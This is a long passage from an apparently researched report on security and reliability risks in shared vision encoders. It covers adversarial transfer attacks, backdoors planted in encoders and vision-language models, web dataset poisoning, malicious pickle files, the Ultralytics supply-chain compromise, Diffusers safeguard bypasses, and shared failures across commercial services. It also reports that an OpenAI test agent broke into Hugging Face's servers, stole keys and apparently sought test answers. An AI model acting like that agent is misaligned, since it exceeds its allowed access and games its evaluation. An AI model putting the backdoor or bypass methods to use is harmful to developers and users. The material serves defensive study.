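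| Surrogate | Shared with OpenVLA | Tasks completed under three versions of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prismatic | Picture encoder and language model | 33 to 41% |
| LLaVA | Language model | 44 to 45% |
| PaliGemma | Neither | Close to the result with a random patch |

The study concludes that sharing a language model is not enough for strong transfer and that the image encoder matters most. The ranking of the three surrogates fits this conclusion, but the gap between Prismatic and LLaVA is only about 4 to 11 percentage points. LLaVA's image encoder is a CLIP model, so its patches may have worked partly because CLIP resembles OpenVLA's SigLIP.

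### Tests on products

Nearly all of these experiments fed altered files straight into research models. The best evidence on commercial products comes from cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that its altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. This showed that an attack on a product was possible, but not how many other cars the signs would fool.

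Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They put stickers computed on public research models onto stop signs and 25 mph signs, and checked whether each car still recognised the signs. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

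Poor reproduction of the attacks does not explain the difference. On research models, the reproduced attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers. Where an attack did work on a car, it could succeed every time, including in one case where the original paper had reported a success rate below 20%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory explains much of the failure. Once one of these cars detects a sign, it remembers the sign until it has driven past. A sticker meant to hide the sign therefore has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. If each of n moments gives the attack an independent chance p, then

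chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of planting a fake one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 such moments, a sticker that works 90% of the time at each moment hides the sign throughout only 12% of the time. A fake sign that works just 10% of the time at each moment gets into the car's memory 88% of the time. These figures assume that the moments are independent, but one camera frame looks much like the next, so the gap is probably smaller in practice. Still, when the researchers took memory into account, some published hiding attacks with reported success rates of about 50 to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker knew the model completely. The road tests covered only hiding attacks, so they don't show how well fake signs work.

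The cars are also an imperfect test of shared encoders, because the manufacturers do not reveal which models they use. The attacks may have failed because the cars' models had little in common with the surrogates. The closest test on products built from a known public model is still Huang and Chen's study of Android apps. They fooled most of their targets, but they gave the altered pictures directly to models they had extracted from the apps, so the attacks did not have to work through a camera.

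Preprocessing can also weaken an attack between the surrogate and the product, because a product may shrink, crop or compress a picture before its encoder receives it. Hu and colleagues normally computed their attacks on randomly resized pictures, and with the ConvNeXt-L surrogate this reduced CAT-Seg's score from 46.17 to 23.34. Without the random resizing, the score fell only to 40.78. An attacker can prepare for ordinary resizing, but unusual preprocessing is harder to anticipate.

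Cameras add further uncertainty, as McCoyd and Wagner's webcam tests showed, and so does distance. A change of 8 steps in 255 is smaller than many differences caused by lighting, and a distant sign may occupy only a few dozen pixels. Printed patches can use much stronger contrasts, but AdvEncoder's patches were pasted into image files and never photographed. Attacks that make only small pixel changes are therefore most relevant to services that accept uploaded files, such as content moderation or image search, where the attacker controls the pixels.

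Heavy fine-tuning can help, as the house-number results suggest, but a company cannot rely on it. Huang and Chen overcame it by imitating the developers' retraining, which was possible because they had identified the public model behind each app. An attacker without that information would have to guess the model or compute the change on a pool of encoders, as Huang and colleagues did, if the product probably uses some version of CLIP.

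## Tampering with a model before others download it

Transfer attacks exploit weaknesses that a public model already has. An attacker who can change the model before others download it can add new weaknesses, which every system built on the changed copy may inherit. The attacker can alter the parameters so that the model misreads images that contain a secret pattern. They can also alter the model's file, or the software that loads it, so that the developer's computer runs the attacker's code.

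### Planting a backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a sticker, is present. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted one in a network that sorts American traffic signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They copied some of the training photographs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto the stop sign in each copy, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. The network learned to read signs from the ordinary photographs, while the copies trained it to classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign.

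The tampered network's average accuracy on ordinary pictures was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained network, so a developer who tested it only on ordinary photographs would have found almost nothing wrong. But it labelled 90.3% of stop signs with a square added as the trigger as speed limits. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled that sign as a speed limit.

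Gu and colleagues then tested whether a backdoor survives reuse. They imagined a developer who downloads the tampered network to read Swedish signs, which fall into five categories instead of three. The developer keeps the encoder fixed and trains the later layers from scratch on clean Swedish photographs. The researchers did the same with an honest network for comparison:

| Network underneath the Swedish system | Accuracy, clean pictures | Accuracy, pictures with the trigger |
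|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Tampered | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Tampered and strengthened | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The Swedish system built from the tampered network was slightly more accurate on clean pictures than the one built from an untampered network, so its developer would have had no reason to reject it. The trigger lowered its accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for the untampered system. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract comes from a strengthened version of the attack. It matches the gap between the untampered system's 70.2% accuracy on pictures with the trigger and the strengthened version's 45.1%. On clean pictures, the strengthened version was 4.4 points less accurate than the untampered system, which a careful developer might notice.

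The backdoor survived because some neurons in the encoder's last layer responded only to the trigger, and the developer's training left them unchanged. A simplified calculation suggests how these neurons affected the new model's predictions. Let t be the output of such a neuron, and let v be the weight that a new final layer gives it, so that the neuron adds v·t to a category's score. In clean pictures t is close to zero, so training would barely move v from its random starting value. When the trigger appears, t would jump and v·t would push the score in an arbitrary direction. To strengthen the attack, Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into these neurons by 20, which makes t, and therefore v·t, larger when the trigger is present.

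This also explains why the attacker could not choose which wrong answer the Swedish system gave, even though the trigger made the system less accurate.

### Backdoors for categories that do not exist yet

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) removed that limit in *Regula Sub-rosa* with what they call a latent backdoor. Suppose an attacker wants to pass as a particular employee at a firm's face-recognition gate. The firm plans to build its system on a public model that recognises celebrities but not this employee.

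The attacker collects a few photographs of the employee and temporarily retrains the public model to recognise them. Next, the attacker computes a small coloured square that moves the features of anyone's photograph towards the employee's. The attacker then adjusts the model's parameters to minimise

J = ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ · D(F_K(x with trigger), φ)

The first term measures the model's ordinary errors, so keeping it low preserves accuracy. In the second term, F_K is the list of features at layer K, φ is the employee's typical features at that layer, and D is the distance between the two. The number λ sets that term's weight. Finally, the attacker puts the original last layer back, so the published model again lists only celebrities.

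The backdoor does nothing until the firm adds its employees as categories. If f is the encoder and g the firm's new final part, a stranger's photograph with the trigger now gives

g(f(stranger with trigger)) ≈ g(f(employee))

The firm itself trains g to attach the employee's name to those features, so its own honest training completes the attack.

Yao and colleagues tested this on four tasks, with a square trigger that covered 4% of the picture:

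| Task | Layers kept fixed | Attack success | Accuracy, tampered model | Accuracy, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3 of 4 | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | 6 of 8 | 100% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 14 of 16 | 100% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 100% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

The attacker had between 3 and 50 pictures of the target. With only one, average success fell, ranging from 47% for digits to 92% for faces. Success also depended on the trigger's pattern, and random patterns worked less than 20% of the time on traffic signs. For faces, the tampered models were 5.6 percentage points less accurate than clean ones, though Yao and colleagues call the accuracy of tampered and clean models comparable. A developer would see that gap only by training a second system on a clean copy of the model, which few would have reason to do.

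The attack requires the developer to leave every layer up to K unchanged. Attackers can encourage this by recommending which layers to freeze in the model's instructions. Such advice would not have looked odd, because Google's and Facebook's tutorials at the time suggested training only the last layer.

*BadEncoder* (2021) applied backdoor attacks to encoders trained without labels. One tampered encoder passed its backdoor to several classifiers built on it for different tasks, and the classifiers kept their normal accuracy. The attack worked on small laboratory models and also on a Google encoder trained on ImageNet and on OpenAI's CLIP.

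Encoders inside image-and-language models are vulnerable too. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders for Large Vision Language Models*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tampered only with the encoder. When the trigger was present, the whole model described things that were not in the picture, and more than 99% of the time it gave the description the attacker had chosen.

### Poisoned pictures from the web

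An attacker without access to a model may still be able to change the images it trains on. LAION-400M, a public dataset for training models like CLIP, lists web addresses and captions instead of storing images. Everyone who trains on it downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the list was compiled. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the old addresses.

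Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that for $60 they could have replaced 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. An earlier experiment suggests that this share could be enough to plant a backdoor. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, did so by doctoring 300 of the 3 million captioned pictures (0.01%) they used to train CLIP-style models. They needed to doctor only three to make a model misclassify one particular picture.

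Together, the two results don't quite demonstrate an attack on a real encoder. The experiment used far fewer pictures than a commercial CLIP model does, and neither study poisoned a model that other people relied on. A dataset's publisher can also list a hash for each picture, a short code calculated from the file's contents, so that downloaders can discard any picture that has changed. This would also discard many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or recompress images.

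### Finding and removing backdoors

A common way to look for a backdoor is to search, for each of a model's categories, for the smallest change that makes the model put any picture in that category. If one category needs an unusually small change, the model may have a backdoor. This search cannot find a latent backdoor in the published model, because that model does not yet have the target category. Searching the developer's training pictures for triggers does not help either, since those pictures are clean. *BadEncoder* reports that the existing defences it tried were insufficient.

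Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, found a way to search without categories. Their method looks for a small pattern that gives many different pictures nearly the same features. A small pattern may be enough to do this in a backdoored encoder, but a clean encoder needs a large one. The method had high accuracy on more than 400 encoders with backdoors of three kinds. But Liu and Zhang later designed a stealthy attack that, they report, the best detectors could not reliably find. A clean result is therefore good evidence only against the kinds of backdoor that the detector's makers tested.

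Fine-tuning several layers of the model, instead of just the last ones, is a more promising defence. It was the only one of the four defences Yao and colleagues tested that disrupted their attack. It changes the layers that hold the backdoor, so the trigger no longer produces the target's features. However, it can also make the system less accurate, particularly when the developer has few training images.

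Yao and colleagues could not plant an effective backdoor in the early layers, because those layers hold so many values that the optimization often failed to converge. They thought an attacker with more data and computing power might succeed. A developer who keeps the early layers fixed is therefore relying on no attacker having planted a backdoor there. Training only a linear probe on top of the encoder leaves any backdoor in the encoder intact.

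There is no documented case of a backdoored vision encoder causing harm in use. Researchers created all the backdoors described here for their own tests. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that public encoders are free of backdoors, because a victim would see one misread image and probably take it for an ordinary mistake. Backdoors are also an awkward way to make many systems fail at once, since the attacker has to get the trigger in front of each camera or into each uploaded file.

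### Files that can run code

Attackers have targeted vision developers with malicious software, which doesn't need a trigger in an image to work. Some model file formats can carry such software more easily than others.

An OpenCV cascade file is meant to contain only data, but the OpenCV code that reads it can have flaws. In January 2020, Cisco's security group Talos published a flaw it had found in the OpenCV 4.1.0 code that reads XML, the text format of cascade files. XML uses an ampersand to introduce special characters, and OpenCV copied the string after the ampersand into a space in memory without checking that it fit. A very long string would overwrite adjacent memory, which could let an attacker run commands on the computer. Talos found a similar flaw in the code that reads JSON, another text format.

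OpenCV fixed both flaws in version 4.2.0. The standard face-detection cascades were harmless, so the danger was to people who loaded one from a stranger. A product with its own old copy of OpenCV would still have had both flaws.

Some newer formats are designed to run code when a file is loaded. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training networks, traditionally saves models in Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, which can include calls to other functions on the computer. Without exploiting any flaw in the pickle software, an attacker can add a call that downloads and starts a program when the developer loads the model.

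Vision software that accepts pickle files is exposed to the same risks. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers MaskFormer Model Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2024) describes how a malicious file for MaskFormer, a network that outlines objects, could run code on the computer of anyone who opened it. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers X-CLIP Checkpoint Conversion Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025) describes a similar flaw in a tool that converts files for X-CLIP, a video model related to CLIP. Developers routinely convert models between formats, and few would think of this as running the model.

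### The Ultralytics packages

In December 2024, attackers inserted malicious code into Ultralytics' software package, which many developers use to run YOLO detectors. The package had 61 million downloads on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. The face-repairing add-on ADetailer also uses it.

The attackers got in through GitHub, the site where Ultralytics develops its code. GitHub can automatically run routine jobs for a project, such as tidying up a change that an outsider proposes. On 4 December, an account called openimbot proposed two changes with commands hidden in their names. One of the automatic jobs pasted the name into a command line, so GitHub's computer ran the hidden commands. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the commands stole access keys and altered a cache of files that the project reused whenever it built a new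 release. An outside researcher had reported the flaw in August. Ultralytics fixed it the same day, but accidentally reintroduced it ten days later.

Four malicious versions reached PyPI over the next three days:

| Version | Available (UTC) | What the added code did |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December 20:51 to 5 December 09:15 | Mined cryptocurrency |
| 8.3.42 | 5 December 12:47 to 13:47 | Mined cryptocurrency |
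| 8.3.45 | 7 December 01:41 to 10:08 | Sent the computer's settings to the attacker |
| 8.3.46 | 7 December 02:27 to 10:09 | Mined cryptocurrency on Linux |

Malicious versions were available for nearly 22 hours in total. Ultralytics' chief executive, Glenn Jocher, started the release of 8.3.42 about three and a half hours after 8.3.41 was removed. That version was infected too, probably because the altered cache was still in place. Versions 8.3.43 and 8.3.44 were clean. The attacker then uploaded the last two malicious versions directly to PyPI with an old access key that Ultralytics had not cancelled.

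In the first two versions, the mining program started when a developer's code created a YOLO model, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), an entry in a public database of software flaws. OSV adds that the malicious code was in the PyPI files but not in the public source code on GitHub, so even a developer who read the source carefully would have missed it. People noticed the attack because mining used so much computing power. Google Colab, a service that runs Python programs on Google's computers, blocked some users for mining, and others saw their processors running at full load. Code that quietly changed a detector's results would not have produced these signs.

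Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, measured how fast the third malicious version spread. It sent stolen data to a free web service that kept only the first 100 messages, which the researchers could read. The first message from a Linux computer arrived less than a minute after the release, and the service reached its limit 43 seconds later. Each run of the code sent two messages, so the 100 messages represent about 50 runs. The runs came from only 24 internet addresses, and 44 of them were on GitHub's automated build machines. Automatic updates can therefore spread a bad release quickly, though these figures don't measure how many finished products it reached.

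Schulz and colleagues found no sign that the attackers had altered any model file. The malicious code was in the Python files that accompanied the YOLO parameters. The effect on developers was much the same as if the model itself had been altered, because they normally need software to load it.

### The Diffusers flaws

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image generators, has about 7 million downloads a month. Some models on the hub need extra Python code. Running a stranger's code is dangerous, so the library is supposed to block it unless the developer approves it through a setting called trust_remote_code. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, July 2026) described three vulnerabilities that bypassed this safeguard.

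All three had the same cause. The library checked for extra code in one step and loaded it in another, using different rules for each. Any code that the check missed but the loading step recognised would run without approval.

The simplest attack needed only a file with the right name. If the developer did not request extra code, the library stored the value None, Python's word for "nothing". The loading step then added ".py" to this value and looked for a file called None.py. An attacker could put a file with that name next to the model, and the library would run it. The check did not look for this file. The attacker could also include a reference to the normal image-generation code so that the model worked as usual and the developer saw nothing strange.

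Another attack relied on timing. The library first downloaded the model's configuration file and checked it, and then downloaded everything else in a separate request. An attacker who controlled the model's page could change the configuration between the two requests, a gap of about 0.3 seconds in Zaban and Shani's tests. Hitting one particular victim would be hard, but a popular model has many. Suppose 10,000 people a day download a model for the first time, at even intervals. The expected number who are between the two requests at a given moment is

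10,000 × 0.3 / 86,400 ≈ 0.035

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. An attacker who made the change once an hour and quickly reversed it would catch a little under one person a day. Anyone who began a download while the changed file was in place would see the usual warning, so the attack would leave some traces.

The third vulnerability covered three related cases reported by another researcher. In one, the developer loaded a model from one page and extra code from another, but the library checked for the code only on the first page. In the other two, the developer loaded a model already on the computer, which skipped the check. According to OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), the code could run even when the developer had explicitly refused it.

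Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0 at the end of April, three months before Zaban and Shani published the details. The new version moved the check to the point where the library loads code. GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) records a demonstration of the timing flaw by researchers but no attacks. Developers who stayed with an older version remained exposed. They could protect themselves against the timing attack by always requesting the same revision of a model, but this would not have helped if that revision already contained a None.py file.

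### Transformers and the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face's Transformers library, which loads many vision encoders as well as language models, has a similar safeguard that has had similar flaws. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported in June that loading a malicious model could run code even if the developer had refused permission. A milder flaw was made public in September. According to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, versions 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 could save a stranger's code to disk before asking for approval, but did not run it without that approval. Version 5.17.0 fixed this. Hugging Face rates the flaw's severity at 4.3 out of 10 and disputes the 7.8 given by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, because the higher score assumes that the code runs.

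An attack on the hub itself could affect far more developers than one malicious page. In July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on Hugging Face's servers, stole access keys and moved through several internal systems. The intruder was an AI agent from OpenAI's test of its own models' hacking abilities, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. Hugging Face believes the agent broke in to steal the answers to the test.

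Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agent tampered with public models or datasets, and says the company checked its published software packages and found them clean. A later, more detailed account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), adds that the agent read five customer datasets that seemed connected to the test, and affected no other customers' models or datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cautions that finding no evidence of tampering does not prove the intruder was unable to change files.

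### Safe formats, scans and signatures

A safe file format can stop a model's weights from carrying a program. Hugging Face's safetensors format contains a short list of names and sizes followed by the numbers, so the program that loads it only has to copy numbers into memory. This removes pickle's built-in danger, though the loading program could still have a flaw like the one in OpenCV's XML reader. The format doesn't change what the numbers do, so a backdoored encoder works just as well in safetensors as in pickle. It also wouldn't have stopped the Diffusers attacks, which used separate Python files next to the weights.

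Scanners search a file for instructions that malicious programs often use. They can catch a crude attack, but legitimate models sometimes need the same instructions. During the Ultralytics incident, users noticed that scanners on Hugging Face had flagged several genuine YOLO files as malicious. Schulz and colleagues traced the alarms to getattr, an ordinary Python function that the files used to find part of YOLO's own code. A clean scan shows only that the file contains none of the patterns the scanner knows. It doesn't show whether the parameters contain a backdoor, and neither does a safe file format.

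A digital signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file's weights are sound. PyPI supports attestations, which are signed records of how and where a project built a package. The first two malicious Ultralytics versions had valid and accurate attestations because the project's own release process had built them, using the altered cache.

Ultralytics claimed that the attack had bypassed PyPI's signing system, but PyPI rejected this claim, according to *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* (Gooding, 2024). The system's signed records, called attestations, showed investigators that the first two packages had come through the normal release process, which narrowed the search to the source code and the build (PyPI, *Supply-chain attack analysis*, 2024). The last two had no attestations, which revealed that someone had uploaded them another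 way. A program that required the expected attestations would have blocked the last two packages but accepted the first two.

A model's signature covers only the exact file that the publisher signed. Converting an encoder to another format, as people often do for phones, changes the file, so the original signature no longer matches. The person who converted it can sign the new file, but a buyer then has to trust that person as well as the original publisher.

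Checks also protect only the people who run them. In 2017, Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pretrained vision networks, which listed a hash for many of its models. The hash for one well-known network did not match the file people were downloading, and none of the 24 comments on the page mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues guessed that the network's author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash.

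## Mistakes that systems built on one model have in common

A shared model can also fail without an attacker, as OpenCV's cascade did when it failed to detect some people's faces. Such failures do the most harm when a person has no alternative. A customer whose bank's system cannot recognise her face can move to another bank, unless the other banks' systems cannot recognise it either.

*Picking on the Same Person* calls this a systemic failure, meaning that every system a person deals with gets that person wrong. Inaccurate systems will often fail the same person by chance. To allow for this, Bommasani and colleagues divide the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate they would expect if the systems' failures were unrelated:

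homogenization ratio = (share of people whom all k systems fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k)

Here f₁ is the first system's failure rate, f₂ the second's, and so on. A ratio of 1 means the systems fail the same people no more often than chance would predict.

Suppose two banks' systems each fail on 10% of customers' photographs. If the failures were unrelated, both would fail on 1%. If both fail on 3%, the ratio of actual to expected shared failures is 0.03 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 3, and among 10,000 customers, 300 rather than 100 are not recognised by either system.

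A ratio of 3 sounds large, but the correlation between the two systems' failures is only (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.22. For two systems with the same failure rate p and correlation r,

ratio = 1 + r(1 − p)/p

Two systems with the same correlation that each fail on only 1% of photographs would have a ratio of 23, although they would jointly fail far fewer people. Ratios are therefore hard to compare between accurate and inaccurate systems.

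Comparing the error rates of groups can miss systemic failures altogether. If two systems both fail the same person in each of two groups of two people, each system fails half of each group. The groups look equally well served, and the ratio of observed to expected systemic failures is 1 when calculated from group averages. The ratio is 0.5 / 0.25 = 2 when calculated from individuals, where 0.5 is the share of people both systems fail and 0.25 is the share expected if the systems failed independently. In most of their experiments, Bommasani and colleagues found higher ratios for individuals than for groups.

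### The component-sharing hypothesis

The component-sharing hypothesis is that systems with common components, such as training data or a pretrained model, produce more systemic failures. Bommasani and colleagues tested it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for visible attributes. One classifier predicted whether the person wore earrings, and another whether the person wore a necklace. A systemic failure here means that both classifiers got the same photograph wrong. Because the classifiers had different tasks, this is not quite the same as two rival products failing at one task.

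The researchers built this pair of classifiers in three ways. They trained linear probes on CLIP's image encoder, fine-tuned CLIP, and trained networks of the same architecture from scratch on CelebA alone. They repeated each version with five random seeds. Probing leaves the two classifiers with the most in common and training from scratch with the least, so the hypothesis predicts ratios in the same order.

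Training from scratch instead gave the highest ratio, so both ways of using CLIP lowered it. Probing gave a higher ratio than fine-tuning, as predicted.

Bommasani and colleagues conjecture that the models trained from scratch also shared a narrow set of training images. Both could learn quirks of CelebA and then fail on the photographs where those quirks misled them. CLIP's much broader training may have made the classifiers built on it less dependent on these quirks. If so, the experiment compared two kinds of sharing and did not include a case without sharing.

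The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, but two others could test it. In the first, researchers would train the earring and necklace models from scratch on separate collections of faces from different sources. If the explanation is right, the ratio should fall. In the second, they would build the earring model on CLIP and the necklace model on a different encoder with equally broad training, such as SigLIP, and compare that pair with two models built on CLIP. Both pairs would benefit from broad data, so a higher ratio for the CLIP pair would suggest that sharing an encoder raises the ratio.

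The paper has some evidence that shared training data matters, though not from images. In credit and census data, models trained on the same records usually failed more of the same people than models trained on different records from the same source. Average accuracy was almost the same in both cases, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

The vision result comes from one collection and two tasks, so it can't settle the hypothesis in general. The researchers started with four tasks but dropped eyeglasses and neckties because they were so easy that the four classifiers never all failed on the same photograph. A parallel experiment on text came closer to the prediction, with linear probes giving the highest ratio. However, a method that left 99.92% of the language model's parameters unchanged had about the same ratio as full fine-tuning. The number of parameters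 that two systems share is evidently a poor guide to how many failures they share.

### Commercial services that fail on the same pictures

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, looked for systemic failures in services that companies were selling between 2020 and 2022. The vision services came from Google, Microsoft and Face++, and sorted photographs of faces into seven emotions. Researchers dispute whether a face reliably reveals emotion at all, but the comparison only requires a set of labels to check the services against. The error rates and observed failures below are the study's, and the last column and the expected rates follow from them:

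| Collection | Pictures | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, if unrelated | All three wrong, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | 15,300 | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4.0 |
| AffectNet | 287,400 | 28%, 32%, 36% | 3.2% | 17.8% | 5.6 |
| ExpW | 31,500 | 27%, 35%, 38% | 3.6% | 18.1% | 5.1 |
| FER+ | 6,400 | 16%, 32%, 32% | 1.6% | 6.6% | 4.1 |

When the most accurate service got a picture wrong, the other two were also both wrong 42% to 67% of the time, depending on the collection. If the failures had been unrelated, the figure would have been 10% to 13%. Customers unhappy with the best service would often have gained nothing by trying the others.

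Improvements to one company's service did little to reduce the errors it shared with both rivals. Across text, speech and image services together, items that both rivals also got wrong made up 27% of the errors that an improving service could have corrected, but only about 10% of those it did correct.

Toups and colleagues could not test whether the services shared components, because the companies disclose so little about them. They did test whether ambiguous pictures explained the joint failures. Ten people had labelled each FER+ picture, and the three services failed together more often on pictures where those people disagreed. But joint failures also exceeded the expected rate on pictures where everyone agreed, so ambiguity is only part of the explanation.

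The study also examined two models for detecting skin cancer, using 656 photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. On the darkest skin, both models were wrong about the same photograph 8.2 percentage points more often than expected if their errors were unrelated. On the lightest skin, this happened 1.5 points less often than expected. An average over all patients would have hidden this difference.

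Two dermatologists who looked at the same photographs showed no significant difference by skin tone, but their errors overlapped even more than the models' did. Overlapping errors are therefore not enough to show that two systems share a model, and tracing a mistake to its source requires other evidence.

### Pictures that CLIP cannot tell apart

One way to trace mistakes is to start with the encoder and look for pictures it confuses. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two large collections for pairs of pictures with nearly the same features in CLIP (cosine similarity above 0.95) but clearly different ones in DINOv2 (below 0.6). It used 150 of these pairs to test systems with simple questions about the differences, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" A system earned credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both pictures.

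People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4V, the best of the systems tested, got credit for 38.7% of the picture pairs, and LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP, for 24.7%. Random guessing would score 25%, and most of the systems did worse. A system that cannot tell two pictures apart tends to give the same answer for both, so it gets one wrong and receives no credit for the pair. If the systems had inherited CLIP's inability to tell the pictures apart, they would therefore be likely to score below 25%.

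The researchers also sorted the questions into nine kinds, such as direction, counting and viewpoint, and checked whether each system did badly on the same kinds as CLIP. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, which both openly use CLIP. It was similar for Google's Bard (0.79) and Gemini (0.72), whose encoders were not public, but only 0.31 for GPT-4V. Google's systems may have used something similar to CLIP, or the same kinds of question may have been difficult for most systems at the time. The estimates are rough because there are only nine kinds, so a measured correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

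Replacing the encoder gives better evidence of the cause. Training LLaVA with DINOv2's features instead of CLIP's raised its score from 5.5% to 13.4%, and a mixture of three-quarters DINOv2 and one-quarter CLIP raised it to 18.7%. Giving CLIP sharper pictures raised the score only to 6.0%. This suggests that much of the weakness came from CLIP rather than the language model. However, without CLIP, LLaVA became worse at following instructions, and its score on a separate test fell from 81.8 to 68.5.

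The comparison also favours DINOv2, because the researchers had picked pairs that DINOv2 could tell apart. MAE is a fairer check because it was not used to choose the pairs. Adding MAE's features to CLIP's in LLaVA-1.5 raised the score slightly, from 24.7% to 27.3%. Adding DINOv2's instead raised it only a little more, to 28.0%.

A developer could not avoid the problem just by choosing a newer relative of CLIP. In a related test of ten encoders from the CLIP family, including SigLIP, larger networks and more training data clearly helped with only two of the nine kinds of question, those about colour and about an object's condition. The test had 15 pairs of each kind, and none of the ten encoders got more than four of the pairs about direction right (27%).

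These scores date from late 2023 and do not show how well current products answer such questions, because newer systems have replaced the ones tested. Newer models still depend on reused pretrained encoders, as Gemma 3 does on SigLIP. A developer today would have to rerun the test on the finished system, because a better language model or extra training may have compensated for some of the encoder's weaknesses.

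### Whether fine-tuning removes an inherited bias

Fine-tuning can leave a bias in place if the developer's pictures never bring it out. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, show why with a simple classifier that scores a picture x by a weighted sum, w · x. Ordinary training changes the weights only by adding multiples of the training pictures:

w_new = w_old + Σ cᵢxᵢ

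Suppose the old weights respond strongly to some pattern v that is entirely absent from the new training images, so that v · xᵢ = 0 for all of them. Then w_new · v = w_old · v, and the fine-tuned classifier responds to the pattern exactly as before.

Deep networks are more complicated, so Salman and colleagues tested the idea on real ones. ImageNet has a category for chain-link fences, and a model trained on it tends to label pictures containing a chain-like pattern "chainlink fence". The researchers adapted such a model to CIFAR-10, whose ten categories of animals and vehicles include no fences, and then laid the pattern over the test pictures. The adapted model's predictions shifted heavily towards one category, but those of a model trained only on CIFAR-10 showed no such shift. A yellow circle, which ImageNet models associate with tennis balls, had a similar effect.

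The bias persisted whether the researchers froze the encoder or fine-tuned the whole network. This is good evidence that the bias was inherited from pretraining, because the test pictures were the same and only the pretraining differed. The result also shows how systems for unrelated tasks could fail at the same time. A wire fence in front of the camera might disturb every system built on that ImageNet model, though each would give a different wrong answer.

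The same study found that social biases can also persist after retraining. The researchers trained a model to judge age on CelebA faces of 4,000 old men, 1,000 young men, 1,000 old women and 4,000 young women, so it learned to associate men with "old". They then retrained it on only women, with equal numbers of young and old faces, but it was still more likely to call a man old. When the encoder was frozen, even retraining on faces balanced by both age and sex did not remove the association.

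Wang and Russakovsky (2023) are more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They pretrained one model to tell men from women and three others to recognise attributes such as hats. They then fine-tuned every layer of each model on 1,024 CelebA pictures to recognise 11 other attributes, and compared how often the models wrongly reported an attribute for women and for men. The model pretrained on gender was no more biased than the others for seven attributes, but it was more biased for the remaining four, which included earrings and bags under the eyes.

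Changing the fine-tuning pictures corrected much of this kind of bias. In one test with a publicly available encoder, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes in the fine-tuning set:

| Women among people with eye bags | Accuracy (AUC) | Gap in false alarms between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points |

AUC is the chance that the model scores a random picture with the attribute above a random picture without it. Moving from 20% to 30% nearly halved the gap without reducing accuracy, and moving to 40% almost closed it but slightly reduced accuracy. More pictures also helped. With about 4,000, pretraining the model on gender no longer made a difference for this attribute.

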